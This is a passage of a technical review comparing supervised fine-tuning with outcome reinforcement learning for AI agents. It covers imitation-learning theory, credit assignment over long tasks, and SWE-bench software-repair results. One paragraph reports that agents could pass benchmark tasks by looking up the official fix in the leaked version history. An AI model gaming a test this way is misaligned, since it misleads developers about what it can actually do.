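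A model can recover from some mistakes within a single answer to a mathematics problem. During outcome RL, R1-Zero began to interrupt its reasoning with "wait" and revisit earlier lines. In the two early experiments, Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. A policy trained on these labels would have earned nothing for correcting an error. That may hardly matter on a short problem, but it could hurt performance on a long task.

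Most of these features give an early step value that shows only later, so the myopia penalty could be larger for agents than for mathematics solvers. But an environment makes steps easier to judge in some ways. An error message right after a command is better evidence about that command than a human annotator has about a line of algebra.

### Chained problems

*H1*, by Motwani and colleagues, chains GSM8K problems together so that a model must carry results forward, which is one feature of longer work. The starting model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.79% of single problems. It solved 35.06% of chains of two and 20.07% of chains of three, compared with the 68.54% and 56.75% expected if errors were independent.

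| Problems in the chain | Independent errors predict | Before training | After RL on single problems | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 82.79% | 86.80% | 85.97% |
| 2 | 68.54% | 35.06% | 37.14% | 58.51% |
| 3 | 56.75% | 20.07% | 21.43% | 36.39% |
| 4 | 46.98% | 6.70% | 6.70% | 18.77% |
| 5 | 38.89% | 3.57% | 3.87% | 9.82% |

The researchers explain the shortfall with a second factor. If sⱼ is the probability that everything is still correct after problem j, then

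sⱼ = p σⱼ sⱼ₋₁

where p is the model's accuracy on a single problem and σⱼ is its reliability at tracking and reusing earlier results at that depth. Independent errors are the case σⱼ = 1. Some of the shortfall could have a duller cause, since chaining changes the numbers in the later questions and may make them harder than the originals.

The last column shows the effect of a curriculum, in which the researchers trained the model by outcome RL for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Training for the model in the column before it used the same amount of compute, all on single problems. The two models look equally good on single problems. On chains of two, the curriculum model's implied success rate per problem is 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the other model, and on chains of five the rates are 0.63 and 0.52. The effect of the curriculum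 is therefore clear on chains of two, but the gap doesn't keep widening on longer chains. The curriculum also raised the starting model's score on AIME 2024 from 5.1% to 10.5%, while RL on single problems raised it only to 6.9%, so the model probably learned more than the format of the chains.

This experiment shows that a tie between two methods on single problems is weak evidence of a tie on longer ones. It doesn't measure the supervision penalty or the myopia penalty, because every model in it was trained on outcome rewards.

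Outcome RL also had trouble with length. When the researchers trained only on chains of five, the model solved 1.49% of them, fewer than before training, because so few attempts earned a reward. In a simplified model of the task, Motwani and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a useful update grows exponentially with length under this approach, but only linearly under the curriculum. Rewarding each correct step also gives linear growth in their proof, which credits each step with the rewards that follow it. The result therefore supports process supervision with summed rewards but does not address myopic process supervision.

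### Errors that lead to more errors

Recovery from mistakes also connects these experiments to longer tasks. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Two possible causes were the length of the text and the models' own earlier mistakes, which may have led them to make more. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

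To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, from none to all, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the conversation stayed the same length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone but still did worse after a history full of errors.

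Self-conditioning matters for imitation because a model that learns from an expert's recordings gets little practice in the situations its own mistakes create. Jiang and colleagues describe the resulting compounding errors as a known weakness of SFT. If outcome RL teaches a model to cope with those situations, the supervision penalty should grow with task length.

Results from thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, seem to confirm this but have two possible explanations. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained these models to pursue the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that earlier turns may influence the models less because the software removes their previous reasoning from the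 conversation and they work out each turn afresh.

The experiment can't fully separate the two, but some of the evidence favours the second. Qwen3 models from the same family showed the effect with thinking switched off, so RL training alone doesn't seem to remove it. Removing earlier turns from the conversation also reduced the effect in models with thinking off, without any new training. Asking these models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate the effect.

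Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning beyond addition, in simulated household tasks, web shopping and general assistant work. Deleting the history is a less practical remedy in tasks like these. An agent halfway through a repair, for example, needs the record of which files it has changed, including the ones it changed wrongly.

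## What theory predicts as tasks get longer

Well before language agents existed, researchers in imitation learning, the study of how to train a policy from demonstrations, worked out how much compounding errors could reduce performance. Their best-known result is that the reduction can grow with the square of the task's length, but this doesn't apply directly to tasks that an agent either passes or fails.

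### How imitation errors compound

The quadratic bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose a task takes T steps, each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and a student has learned from recordings of an expert. In situations the expert would reach, the student picks a different action from the expert a fraction εₜ of the time at step t, and a fraction ε of the time on average across all steps.

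Until its first mistake, the student is on the expert's path, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that it may be in a situation that no recording covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one. Adding up over all the places where the first mistake could fall gives

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

Some tasks are this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous output, the paper's formula gives about 0.5 expected mistakes over 10 items and 29 over 100, or about 55 times as many for a sequence ten times as long.

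The square appears because a mistake can add to the loss at every later step. On a pass-or-fail task, an agent can lose only the one pass, however early it goes wrong. Each first mistake then adds at most 1 to the loss, and the same sum gives a total of at most Tε. With ε at 1% and 50 steps, the loss is at most 50 percentage points, compared with about 40 if the errors are independent and each one is fatal. Classical compounding on pass-or-fail tasks is therefore no worse than a constant per-step deficit, which is the null hypothesis when testing for a growing penalty.

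There is still some room for growth beyond the null. In the worst case, every departure from the expert's path is fatal, but on short tasks perhaps four in five do no harm. If the expert always passes, a researcher would then infer a per-step deficit of about 0.2ε. On long tasks, departures may accumulate until the student can't recover, and the implied deficit could rise towards ε. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that earlier errors lead to more errors. The deficit could exceed ε only if the student also made more mistakes on the expert's path as tasks got longer.

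### Corrections on the student's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains a student on the expert's recordings and lets it attempt the task. The expert then labels each situation the student reached with the action it would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the data, retrains the student on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. If a student repairing the prime-number script edited the wrong line, the expert might label the next step as undoing the edit. For a language agent, a stronger model could serve as the expert.

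Ross and colleagues prove that if a student policy has error rate ε on the states it visits, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound follows from starting with the expert doing all T steps and replacing it with the student one step at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement changes the cost only if the student's action differs from the expert's, which happens a fraction ε of the time on average, and it then adds at most u, so all T replacements add at most uTε.

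If an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays constant and the performance loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². If one mistake ruins every later step, u can be as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise finds that querying the expert during training can't improve on plain copying in the worst case. On a pass-or-fail task, u is at most 1. It is close to 0 if the mistake is opening the wrong file, and close to 1 if the mistake is deleting the only copy of a needed file.

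The ε in the DAgger bound is also harder to keep small than the ε in the quadratic bound, because it includes errors in the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. The number of training rounds in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT, so longer tasks take more of the expert's time.

DAgger is still imitation learning, but it trains on the student's own trajectories instead of the expert's, and it never uses the final result as a reward. The classical argument therefore predicts that learning from someone else's trajectories reduces capability, and only indirectly that supervision does. If compounding errors explained all of SFT's trouble on long tasks, expert labels on the student's own attempts could remove much of it without any outcome RL.

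### When the dependence on length disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even plain copying can avoid the dependence on length. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT objective used for language models. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

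expert's reward − student's reward ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of recorded trajectories and |Π| is the number of policies the student could end up with. (For a neural network, a measure of complexity replaces ln|Π|.) The length T doesn't appear.

The proof considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. As a simple case, suppose every candidate policy is deterministic and one of them is the expert's. The logarithmic loss is infinite for any candidate that disagrees with even one recorded action, so training keeps only candidates that match all N recordings. A candidate that would depart from the expert's actions at least once in a fraction q of episodes matches all N recordings with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−qN). With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that training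 keeps any candidate with q above 1.7%. Otherwise, the student loses at most 1.7% of R, whether the episodes have 10 steps or 1,000.

In the classical argument, ε stayed fixed as T grew. Here the chance of leaving the path at any given step shrinks as T grows, because a longer trajectory tests each candidate at more steps. But N is the number of trajectories, so if a developer has a fixed number of recorded steps, tasks of 100 steps yield a tenth as many trajectories as tasks of 10 steps, and the bound is ten times as large.

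One condition is that the total reward R must not grow with task length T. Language agents meet this condition when they are graded by a pass-or-fail test, where R = 1. If the score is instead a sum of points for each step, R grows with T and so does the bound.

The policy's complexity must not grow with length either. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, as the theorem requires, but longer tasks may still call for a more complicated policy. Foster and colleagues trained students on recordings from expert networks of the same design, at several task lengths. The loss didn't rise with length for a simulated walking figure, and it fell slightly in an Atari game. It rose when the task was to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and they found that the expert network needed for this task also became more complex. Software repair may be more like the brackets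 than like walking, because an agent on a long repair has to keep track of what it has already tried. This is a guess, since none of the experiments used a language agent.

Agents are least likely to meet the condition that the student can represent the expert's policy. A small model may be unable to reproduce a large teacher's choices, and a programmer who wrote the code may act on memories that aren't in the agent's history. If the best available student still disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε₀ of steps, Foster and colleagues show that a standard form of copying can lose an additional amount proportional to R·T·ε₀, so the loss can again grow with task length. They avoid this by assuming that the student's distribution over whole trajectories is close to the expert's, which is harder to achieve on long tasks. If the chi-squared divergence they use is 0.01 at each step and the steps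 are independent, it is about 0.1 over 10 steps and 1.7 over 100.

A language model used as a teacher usually samples its actions at random. When R is fixed, the loss still doesn't depend on task length, but in general it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The term that shrinks this slowly depends on how much the teacher's results vary. In a deterministic environment, keeping only passing trajectories might remove that term, because the recordings then look like those of an expert who always passes, but the student would have to be able to represent that improved expert.

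Three papers study the same issue for text that a model generates without an environment. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if training shows every step of a chain, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the chain's length, provided the next-step rule is deterministic and comes from a simple enough class. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for online learning, in which examples arrive one at a time. For rules that choose at random, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that learning each step to an error of ε/M guarantees an error of at most ε over M steps. Under this guarantee, each step in a 100-step chain must be learned 100 times as accurately as a single step on its own. This is only an upper bound on the difficulty, since the proof uses one randomly chosen step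 from each recorded chain and discards the rest.

All of these results compare a student with its teacher, but the supervision penalty is the gap between the student and an agent trained by outcome RL, which may be better or worse than the teacher. A student could match its teacher at every task length and still fall further behind the RL agent as tasks get longer, if outcome RL found strategies for long tasks that the teacher lacked.

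### Feedback on results and feedback on steps

Outcome RL has its own difficulty with length, because one result has to teach the agent about many steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this needn't be a severe handicap. They start with recorded trajectories that carry only a total reward and fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing it so that the step rewards add up to the observed totals. Any RL method that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. The error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

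T^(3/2) · √( C ln(|𝓡|/δ) / N )

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. C, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded policy took it.

They conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in T. Those factors can be large. If C stays fixed, N must grow in proportion to T³ to keep this bound constant, which means a thousand times as many trajectories for tasks ten times as long. The theorem rules out exponential growth in difficulty with task length, but only when the recorded data cover the new policy's behaviour well.

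Good coverage is hard to achieve for language agents. An agent's state is normally its whole history, and only one path leads to each history, so C is the same as the corresponding ratio for whole trajectories. If the new policy gives each action in some trajectory 1.2 times its old probability, the ratio for that trajectory is about 9,100 after 50 steps. C can be far smaller when many paths lead to the same state, but an agent benefits from this only if the learner can treat many histories as one state, for example because they leave the same files on disk.

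Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to agents that explore for themselves. They also find that the number of attempts needed grows with T³ when a similar coverage measure stays bounded. But they show that a large gap between outcome and step rewards can also arise for reasons other than length. In a two-step problem they construct, learning from outcomes takes exponentially many attempts in d, the number of dimensions of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes only about d².

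Two works from 2026 claim that outcome feedback does fall behind as chains get longer. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, considers how many labelled examples it takes to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. Labels on final answers alone don't show which step went wrong, so the verifier has to infer it. Under Guo's theorem, training on outcome labels takes about T/ln T times as many examples as training on step labels, where T is the number of steps. That is 6.7 times as many at 20 steps and 21.7 times as many at 100. The result holds if different models can reach the same answers by different reasoning.

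Those two figures are predictions. On the MATH problems, whose solutions averaged 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8, where the formula gives 5.4. A measurement at one average length can't show whether the ratio grows as T/ln T. The theorem's two error bounds also grow in proportion to T and differ only in logarithmic terms, so they don't by themselves imply the ratio. The ratio comes from a doctoral thesis, whereas Ross and Bagnell's bound and DAgger were both published at AISTATS, a peer-reviewed conference.

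Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a much larger gap for steps far from the end. Suppose a learner wants to know whether some step was good or bad, and k steps remain before the result. Later steps blur the difference, since a bad state may be repaired and a good one spoiled. If a fraction η of the statistical difference survives each step, at most ηᵏ of it reaches the result. With n observed results and an initial difference of Δ², the learner can only judge steps within about

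k = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

of the end. For a million results and Δ² = 0.1, that is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if it is 0.7. More attempts from the same point help only a little, because the number needed grows exponentially with k.

When a step hardly changes the chance of success under the current policy, the signal for judging it is weak, but a mistake there also loses little for now. The step may matter more as the agent improves. For example, a good program design achieves little if the agent can't write the code, but it could decide the result once the agent can.

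The results fit together because they concern different problems:

| Result | What the learner is trying to find | Extra data for outcome feedback | What the gap depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A good policy from recorded data | At most polynomial in T | Coverage |
| Chen and colleagues | A good policy by exploring | Exponential in d, even at two steps | Complexity of the reward |
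| Guo | A verifier | About T/ln T times as much | Whether the faulty step is hidden |
| Emadi | The quality of one early step | Exponential in the steps remaining | How fast later steps blur the signal |

Guo's ratio of T/ln T is smaller than a polynomial factor such as T³, so it would be compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem even if both results concerned policies. Emadi's exponential gap requires coverage that worsens exponentially with length, and Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to that case.

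None of this shows that a myopic agent would do better on long tasks. In Jia and colleagues' method, the agent still maximises the sum of the step rewards. They also prove that a step reward can be the action's advantage. The advantage is how much the action changes the expected final reward compared with what some reference policy would usually do in that state. If a judge could estimate advantages, those estimates would already account for the action's later effects, so a myopic learner might need little credit from later steps. However, errors in the estimates can add up over the task.

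### How outcome RL runs out of mixed results

The most immediate problem for outcome RL on long tasks is that the model may learn nothing from a task if its attempts all fail or all pass. Golubev and colleagues score each attempt relative to its group's average, so in either case every score is zero.

With independent steps and a per-step success rate of p, an agent again completes a task of T steps with probability q = pᵀ. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure is

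1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

| Steps | Success rate, p = 0.95 | Mixed groups, p = 0.95 | Success rate, p = 0.99 | Mixed groups, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| 50 | 8% | 47% | 61% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% | 37% | 97% |
| 300 | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% | 5% | 33% |

For the agent with p = 0.95, nearly all ten-step tasks are useful for training, but only about half of 50-step tasks and one in twenty 100-step tasks are. A 100-step task also takes about ten times as much compute to attempt as a ten-step task. To have an even chance of at least one success on a 100-step task, the developer would need about 117 attempts instead of eight.

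Very short tasks also produce few mixed groups, because the agent nearly always passes them, so outcome RL first gains signal and then loses it as tasks get longer. The length at which it loses signal increases as the agent improves. At p = 0.99, 97% of groups on 100-step tasks are mixed. A developer who trains on shorter tasks first, as Motwani and colleagues did with their chained problems, may therefore be able to train on longer ones later.

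Rejection-sampled fine-tuning also has too few successes to train on when tasks are long. SFT on an expert's existing recordings avoids this problem. Having a judge score each step avoids it too, because eight tries at a single step have a 34% chance of including both a right and a wrong action, whether the task has ten steps or 300.

### What decides whether the penalty grows

At fixed compute, the supervision penalty could grow, stay flat or shrink as tasks get longer, and a different quantity decides each case.

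The capability penalty grows with task length if the student keeps making mistakes it can't undo while outcome RL still gets useful training signal. The quantity to measure is uε, where ε is the student's error rate in the states it reaches itself and u is how much an error reduces performance. For the penalty to grow beyond what the null hypothesis predicts, the student's uε has to exceed the outcome-RL agent's by a margin that increases with task length.

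The penalty can stay flat as tasks get longer if the student's chance of leaving the teacher's path at least once during a task doesn't rise, and the gap between the teacher and the agent trained with outcome RL stays the same. Foster and colleagues' assumptions guarantee the first condition for a fixed number of recordings, but not for a fixed number of recorded steps.

The penalty shrinks if outcome RL runs out of mixed groups (sets of attempts at the same task that include both successes and failures) before SFT runs out of good recordings. The supply of mixed groups depends on the starting model's success rate on the long tasks and the number of attempts the budget allows for each one. With eight attempts, mixed groups become scarce once the success rate falls well below one in eight. The penalty could become negative, meaning SFT would produce the better agent.

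The myopia penalty depends on how much of an action's later value the step reward leaves out. The penalty may stay flat if judges can foresee an action's effects equally well on short and long tasks. If longer tasks delay those effects beyond what judges can foresee, the penalty grows, unless the signal from the final result weakens even faster.

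## Supervised fine-tuning and outcome reinforcement learning on software repair

Several groups have trained software repair agents in stages, usually SFT and then RL, and published the scores after each stage. Adding RL to a fine-tuned model changed its score by −1.6 to +18.5 percentage points. But one of the best agents of its size was trained only on recordings, and it beats a well-known agent that another group trained from the same starting model using only RL.

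### SWE-bench

Most of these experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the report and a copy of the project from before the fix. Its repair counts if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The DeepChem repair has the same format, with one test of the first kind and none of the second. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI had people check.

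An agent typically takes 60 to 80 turns on such a task if its budget allows. A strong agent recorded in *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averaged 62.5 turns on similar tasks, with a limit of 100. The fine-tuned models compared in *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) averaged between 66 and 77 steps. Other groups allow far fewer turns. *SWE-Dev* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) set the limit at 30 for most experiments, and giving its largest model 45 more turns raised the model's score from 34.0% to 36.6%.

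Tao and colleagues sort the tasks, which range from minutes to hours, into three tiers by how long they would take a human: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. To do the sorting, they trained a model on 1,500 tasks with human difficulty labels, and it chose the right tier for 70% of unseen tasks. They got slightly better results by ordering their training data by the number of turns in each recording. Success rates fell almost linearly as turns increased (a correlation of −0.95). Some of that fall probably reflects agents that got stuck and kept going, so it doesn't show how much harder the longer tasks are.

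In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September. The tasks that models often fail probably include many of the longest, so the faulty tests could hide a difference between methods on long tasks, where a growing penalty would appear. Comparisons between two versions of one model are less affected, because both versions share what the starting model memorised and face the same tests.

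The benchmark also had a leak until September 2025. Its copies of the projects could include later commits, so an agent could look up the official fix in the version history. Tao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scores 57.6% with the leak and 52.6% without it. Many older published scores may include passes obtained this way, and it isn't clear how many.

### What RL adds to a fine-tuned model

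Golubev and colleagues tested one 72-billion-parameter model before training, after rejection-sampled fine-tuning on its own successes, and after each of two stages of outcome RL. They also tested it on two sets of newer tasks, from May and June 2025, that weren't in its training data.

| Stage | Verified, one attempt | Verified, any of ten attempts | May tasks | June tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
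| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| RL, up to 40 turns | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| RL, up to 80 turns | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

RL added 18.5 points to the fine-tuned model's score on Verified, twice what fine-tuning had added. But the fine-tuning was only a warm-up, mostly to fix the untrained model's main problem, which was writing commands in the wrong format. It consisted of a single pass over the successful recordings, with 50 updates. The researchers then ran more than 100 rounds of RL with at least 1,000 attempts in each, for a total of at least 100,000 new attempts. They had selected the fine-tuning data from roughly 72,000. Some of the 18.5 points may therefore come from more training and fresher data instead of from the reward.

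The second RL stage is the part of the experiment most relevant to task length. The researchers doubled the turn limit and the amount of text the model could keep in view, and removed the easiest tasks and those the model had never solved. The average number of steps per attempt and the number of attempts that ended with a submitted repair both grew considerably. The score rose by 3.3 points on Verified. It fell by 1.5 points on the May tasks and rose by 0.5 on the June tasks, but neither change was larger than the measurement error. The gain on Verified is hard to interpret because the researchers also gave the final model twice as much room for text during testing as the earlier version.

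A detail of the reward complicates the growth in steps. The model lost points for every turn beyond the tenth, and the size of the deduction depended on the turn limit:

deduction = (turns − 10) / (turn limit − 10)

In the first stage, a successful repair that took all 40 turns earned 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a failure in under ten turns. In the second stage, the same repair earned about 0.57. The agent may have taken more steps partly because the penalty for them was smaller. The first stage also discouraged the long attempts that a hard repair can need, so the experiment may understate what outcome RL can teach on long tasks.

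Three works also report scores for the same model after SFT and after RL. *SWE-Master* (2026) covers a 4-billion-parameter model, and Han and colleagues (2026) cover models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trains on 230 of the Verified tasks and tests on the other 270.

| Source | Model | After SFT | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | 72B | 20.5% | 39.0% | +18.5 |
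| *SWE-Master* | 4B | 27.6% | 33.4% | +5.8 |
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | One model, 270 tasks | 35.2% | 39.6% | +4.4 |
| Han and colleagues | 4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | −1.6 |
| Han and colleagues | 30B | 59.2% | 61.1% | +1.9 |

The last three rows use versions of RL that reward only the test result. Both works got higher scores with richer rewards.

RL added the most to the weakest fine-tuned model and little or nothing to the two strongest. Good supervised training may leave less for RL to improve. But the models, data and amounts of RL all differ, and five rows are too few to separate their effects. The sampling error on a score from 500 tasks is about two points, so neither of Han and colleagues' changes clearly differs from zero.

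The gain also depends on where the reward comes from. *SWE-RM* (2025) replaced the test result with a rating from a trained model that does not run the code. RL with that reward scored three points higher than RL with test results, a difference about as large as some of the gains in the table.

### The sequential-pipeline confound

None of these experiments measures the supervision penalty, because RL began where SFT left off. Let S be a model's score after SFT, R its score after outcome RL from the same starting point, and Q its score after SFT followed by RL. The supervision penalty is R − S, but these experiments report Q − S, and

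Q − S = (R − S) + (Q − R)

The last term is the benefit that RL gets from starting with a fine-tuned model. For Golubev and colleagues' model, S is 20.5% and Q is 39.0%, but nobody measured R. If RL alone had reached 30%, the supervision penalty would be 9.5 points. If RL alone had reached only 15%, the penalty would be −5.5 points, and SFT alone would have been better than RL alone, even though RL added 18.5 points after SFT.

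The data suggest that RL benefited from the warm-up. Fine-tuning raised the share of Verified tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts from 31% to 43%. If the training tasks are similar, RL could learn from successful attempts on about 40% more tasks than it could have without the warm-up. On the other tasks, the model would see only failures. The deduction for extra turns could still make their rewards differ, but that would only teach the model to give up sooner.

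The same figures show that mixed groups are rarer than they would be if all tasks were equally hard. If every attempt had an 11.4% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success on 70% of tasks. The actual figure was 31%, because the model solved some tasks often and most of them never. Fixing badly formatted commands helped, but the share of tasks the model never solves could be even larger in a collection of longer tasks.

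RL can work on repair tasks without a warm-up. Golubev and colleagues report that DeepSWE, a 2025 agent with 32 billion parameters, rose from 23.0% to 42.2% through RL without a teacher. They also list SkyRL-Agent, a 14-billion-parameter agent trained without a teacher, which rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%. R varies a great deal between RL projects, so we can't use one model's result to fill in the missing number for another.

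A fair comparison also needs a model that gets more SFT instead of RL, using the same amount of compute. Wang and colleagues come close to providing one, but their RL was offline, so the model learned from recorded attempts instead of making new ones as it improved. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning on 2,000 successful recordings reached 18.0%. The better of their two offline RL methods, which also learned from failures, effectively tied it, reaching 17.0% with 1,800 recordings. One explanation is that much of online RL's benefit comes from new attempts by the improving model, and that rewarding old recordings does little more than filtering them. But the offline methods might just have been weak.

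### The strongest supervised result

Tao and colleagues tested how far SFT could go without RL. They collected 32,000 tasks, 18,000 from real projects and the rest with bugs they inserted automatically. They ran the open-weight coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B on these tasks and kept about 14,100 recordings in which the repair passed. Adding 4,000 recordings in which the agent found the right file but failed to fix the bug raised their smaller model's score by 1.2 points.

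Ordinary SFT on these recordings raised Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, from 23.2% to 48.8%. Two refinements brought it to 52.6%. Presenting tasks with short recordings before those with long ones added less than a point. Leaving the agent's mistaken actions out of the training loss, while keeping them in the history, added about two points. This way, the student learns the step the teacher took to recover from a mistake without learning to make the mistake. Imitation theory predicts that practice in recovering from mistakes should help on long tasks, though the mistakes here are the teacher's, not the student's.

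DeepSWE also started from Qwen3-32B, so the two agents are unusually comparable. The SFT agent scored 52.6%, 10.4 points more than the 42.2% DeepSWE scored with RL. If DeepSWE's score includes repairs copied from the version history, it would be fairer to compare it with the SFT agent's score with the leak, 57.6%, which is 15.4 points higher. When each agent made 16 attempts per task and a trained verifier picked one, the scores were almost equal, at 58.8% for SFT and 59.0% for RL. DeepSWE may be able to solve about as many tasks but less reliably, though the near-equal scores are weak evidence for this because the two agents used different verifiers.

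The largest difference between the two agents is that DeepSWE learned from its own attempts, while the SFT agent copied Qwen3-Coder, a model fifteen times its size. If Qwen3-Coder's training included outcome RL, the SFT agent has picked up some of the results by imitation, as DeepSeek's small models did in mathematics. Even if it didn't, the comparison is still between learning from a stronger model and learning alone. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger agent to record, so it can't use this result to estimate how much capability it would lose by using SFT.

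The researchers followed an 8-billion-parameter version of the SFT agent through four passes over the data. Early in training, it failed most often because it didn't reproduce the bug. After the first pass, about 35% of its failures came from running out of turns. By the end, it mostly failed because it edited the wrong place or wrote an incorrect fix. Raising the turn limit helped up to somewhere between 100 and 140 turns, but made little difference beyond that. These results are at least some evidence that imitation can teach an agent to finish work that takes dozens of turns. They don't rule out compounding errors, because a wrong fix at turn 80 can follow from a misreading at turn 10.

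The recordings also over-represent small repairs. The teacher produced 9,100 passing recordings on 13,710 tasks with inserted bugs, but only 5,010 on 18,409 real tasks. The official fix for a real task changed 138 lines in 3.7 files on average, compared with 19 lines in one file for an inserted bug. Keeping only passing recordings therefore leaves a smaller share of large repairs. If an agent trained on such data does badly on long tasks, it may be because the data contained few of them.

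### Why published scores do not rank the methods

Agents from different projects score differently for many reasons besides the training method. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a common starting point, scores from 6.2% to 14.3% before further training, depending on who tested it and with what scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). Such differences can account for a large part of a trained agent's lead.

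Results also vary widely within SFT. In 2024, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on passing recordings from the SWE-Gym task collection and got 20.6%. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) repeated the recipe on the same model and tasks with a newer teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and got 39.6%. The two runs may have differed in other settings too, but the 19-point gain is larger than any in the table of RL gains. If one group's SFT result differs from another group's RL result, the gap could easily be due to the age of the SFT teacher rather than the training method.

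Even the labels for scaffold and training method are unreliable. Tao and colleagues list DeepSWE under a different scaffold than Han and colleagues do. They also list *SWE-Dev* as an RL system, although Wang and colleagues report that their largest gains came from rejection-sampled fine-tuning. Sorting the published scores by the "training" column would therefore count some supervised results as evidence for RL. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe *SWE-Lego* and similar projects as not directly comparable with their own work because model sizes, data amounts and training setups differ.

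The highest scores for open models of about 30 billion parameters come from agents trained with SFT and then RL. For example, *SWE-Master*'s larger model scored 61.4%, and Han and colleagues' best model scored 63.5%. These results show that the combination works, but not how well either method would work alone. Han and colleagues' larger model had already scored 59.2% before any RL.

### Feedback on steps

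Most of the methods so far learn from whole attempts. *From Patches to Trajectories* uses the official fix to judge the steps of a recording as the teacher produces it. A model first works backwards from the fix to a graph of the facts and actions that lead to it, usually about 18 per task. For example, an agent has to see the faulty function before it can diagnose the fault, and has to diagnose the fault before it can justify an edit. Each step gets a progress score:

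progress = newly established items / items that were ready to be established

A step scores zero if it establishes anything out of order, for example if the agent makes the correct edit without having looked for the cause. Otherwise, if three facts are within reach and the agent finds one of them, the step scores one third.

The teacher never sees the fix. It proposes several ten-step continuations, and the curating program may change one step in a proposal to steer it towards a missing fact. The program picks the shortest proposal that makes enough progress, keeps its first five steps and repeats the process. If the finished repair fails the tests, the program discards the recording. The student then learns from the remaining recordings by supervised fine-tuning.

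| Student and teacher | Test filter only | Curated, same amount of data | Curated, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

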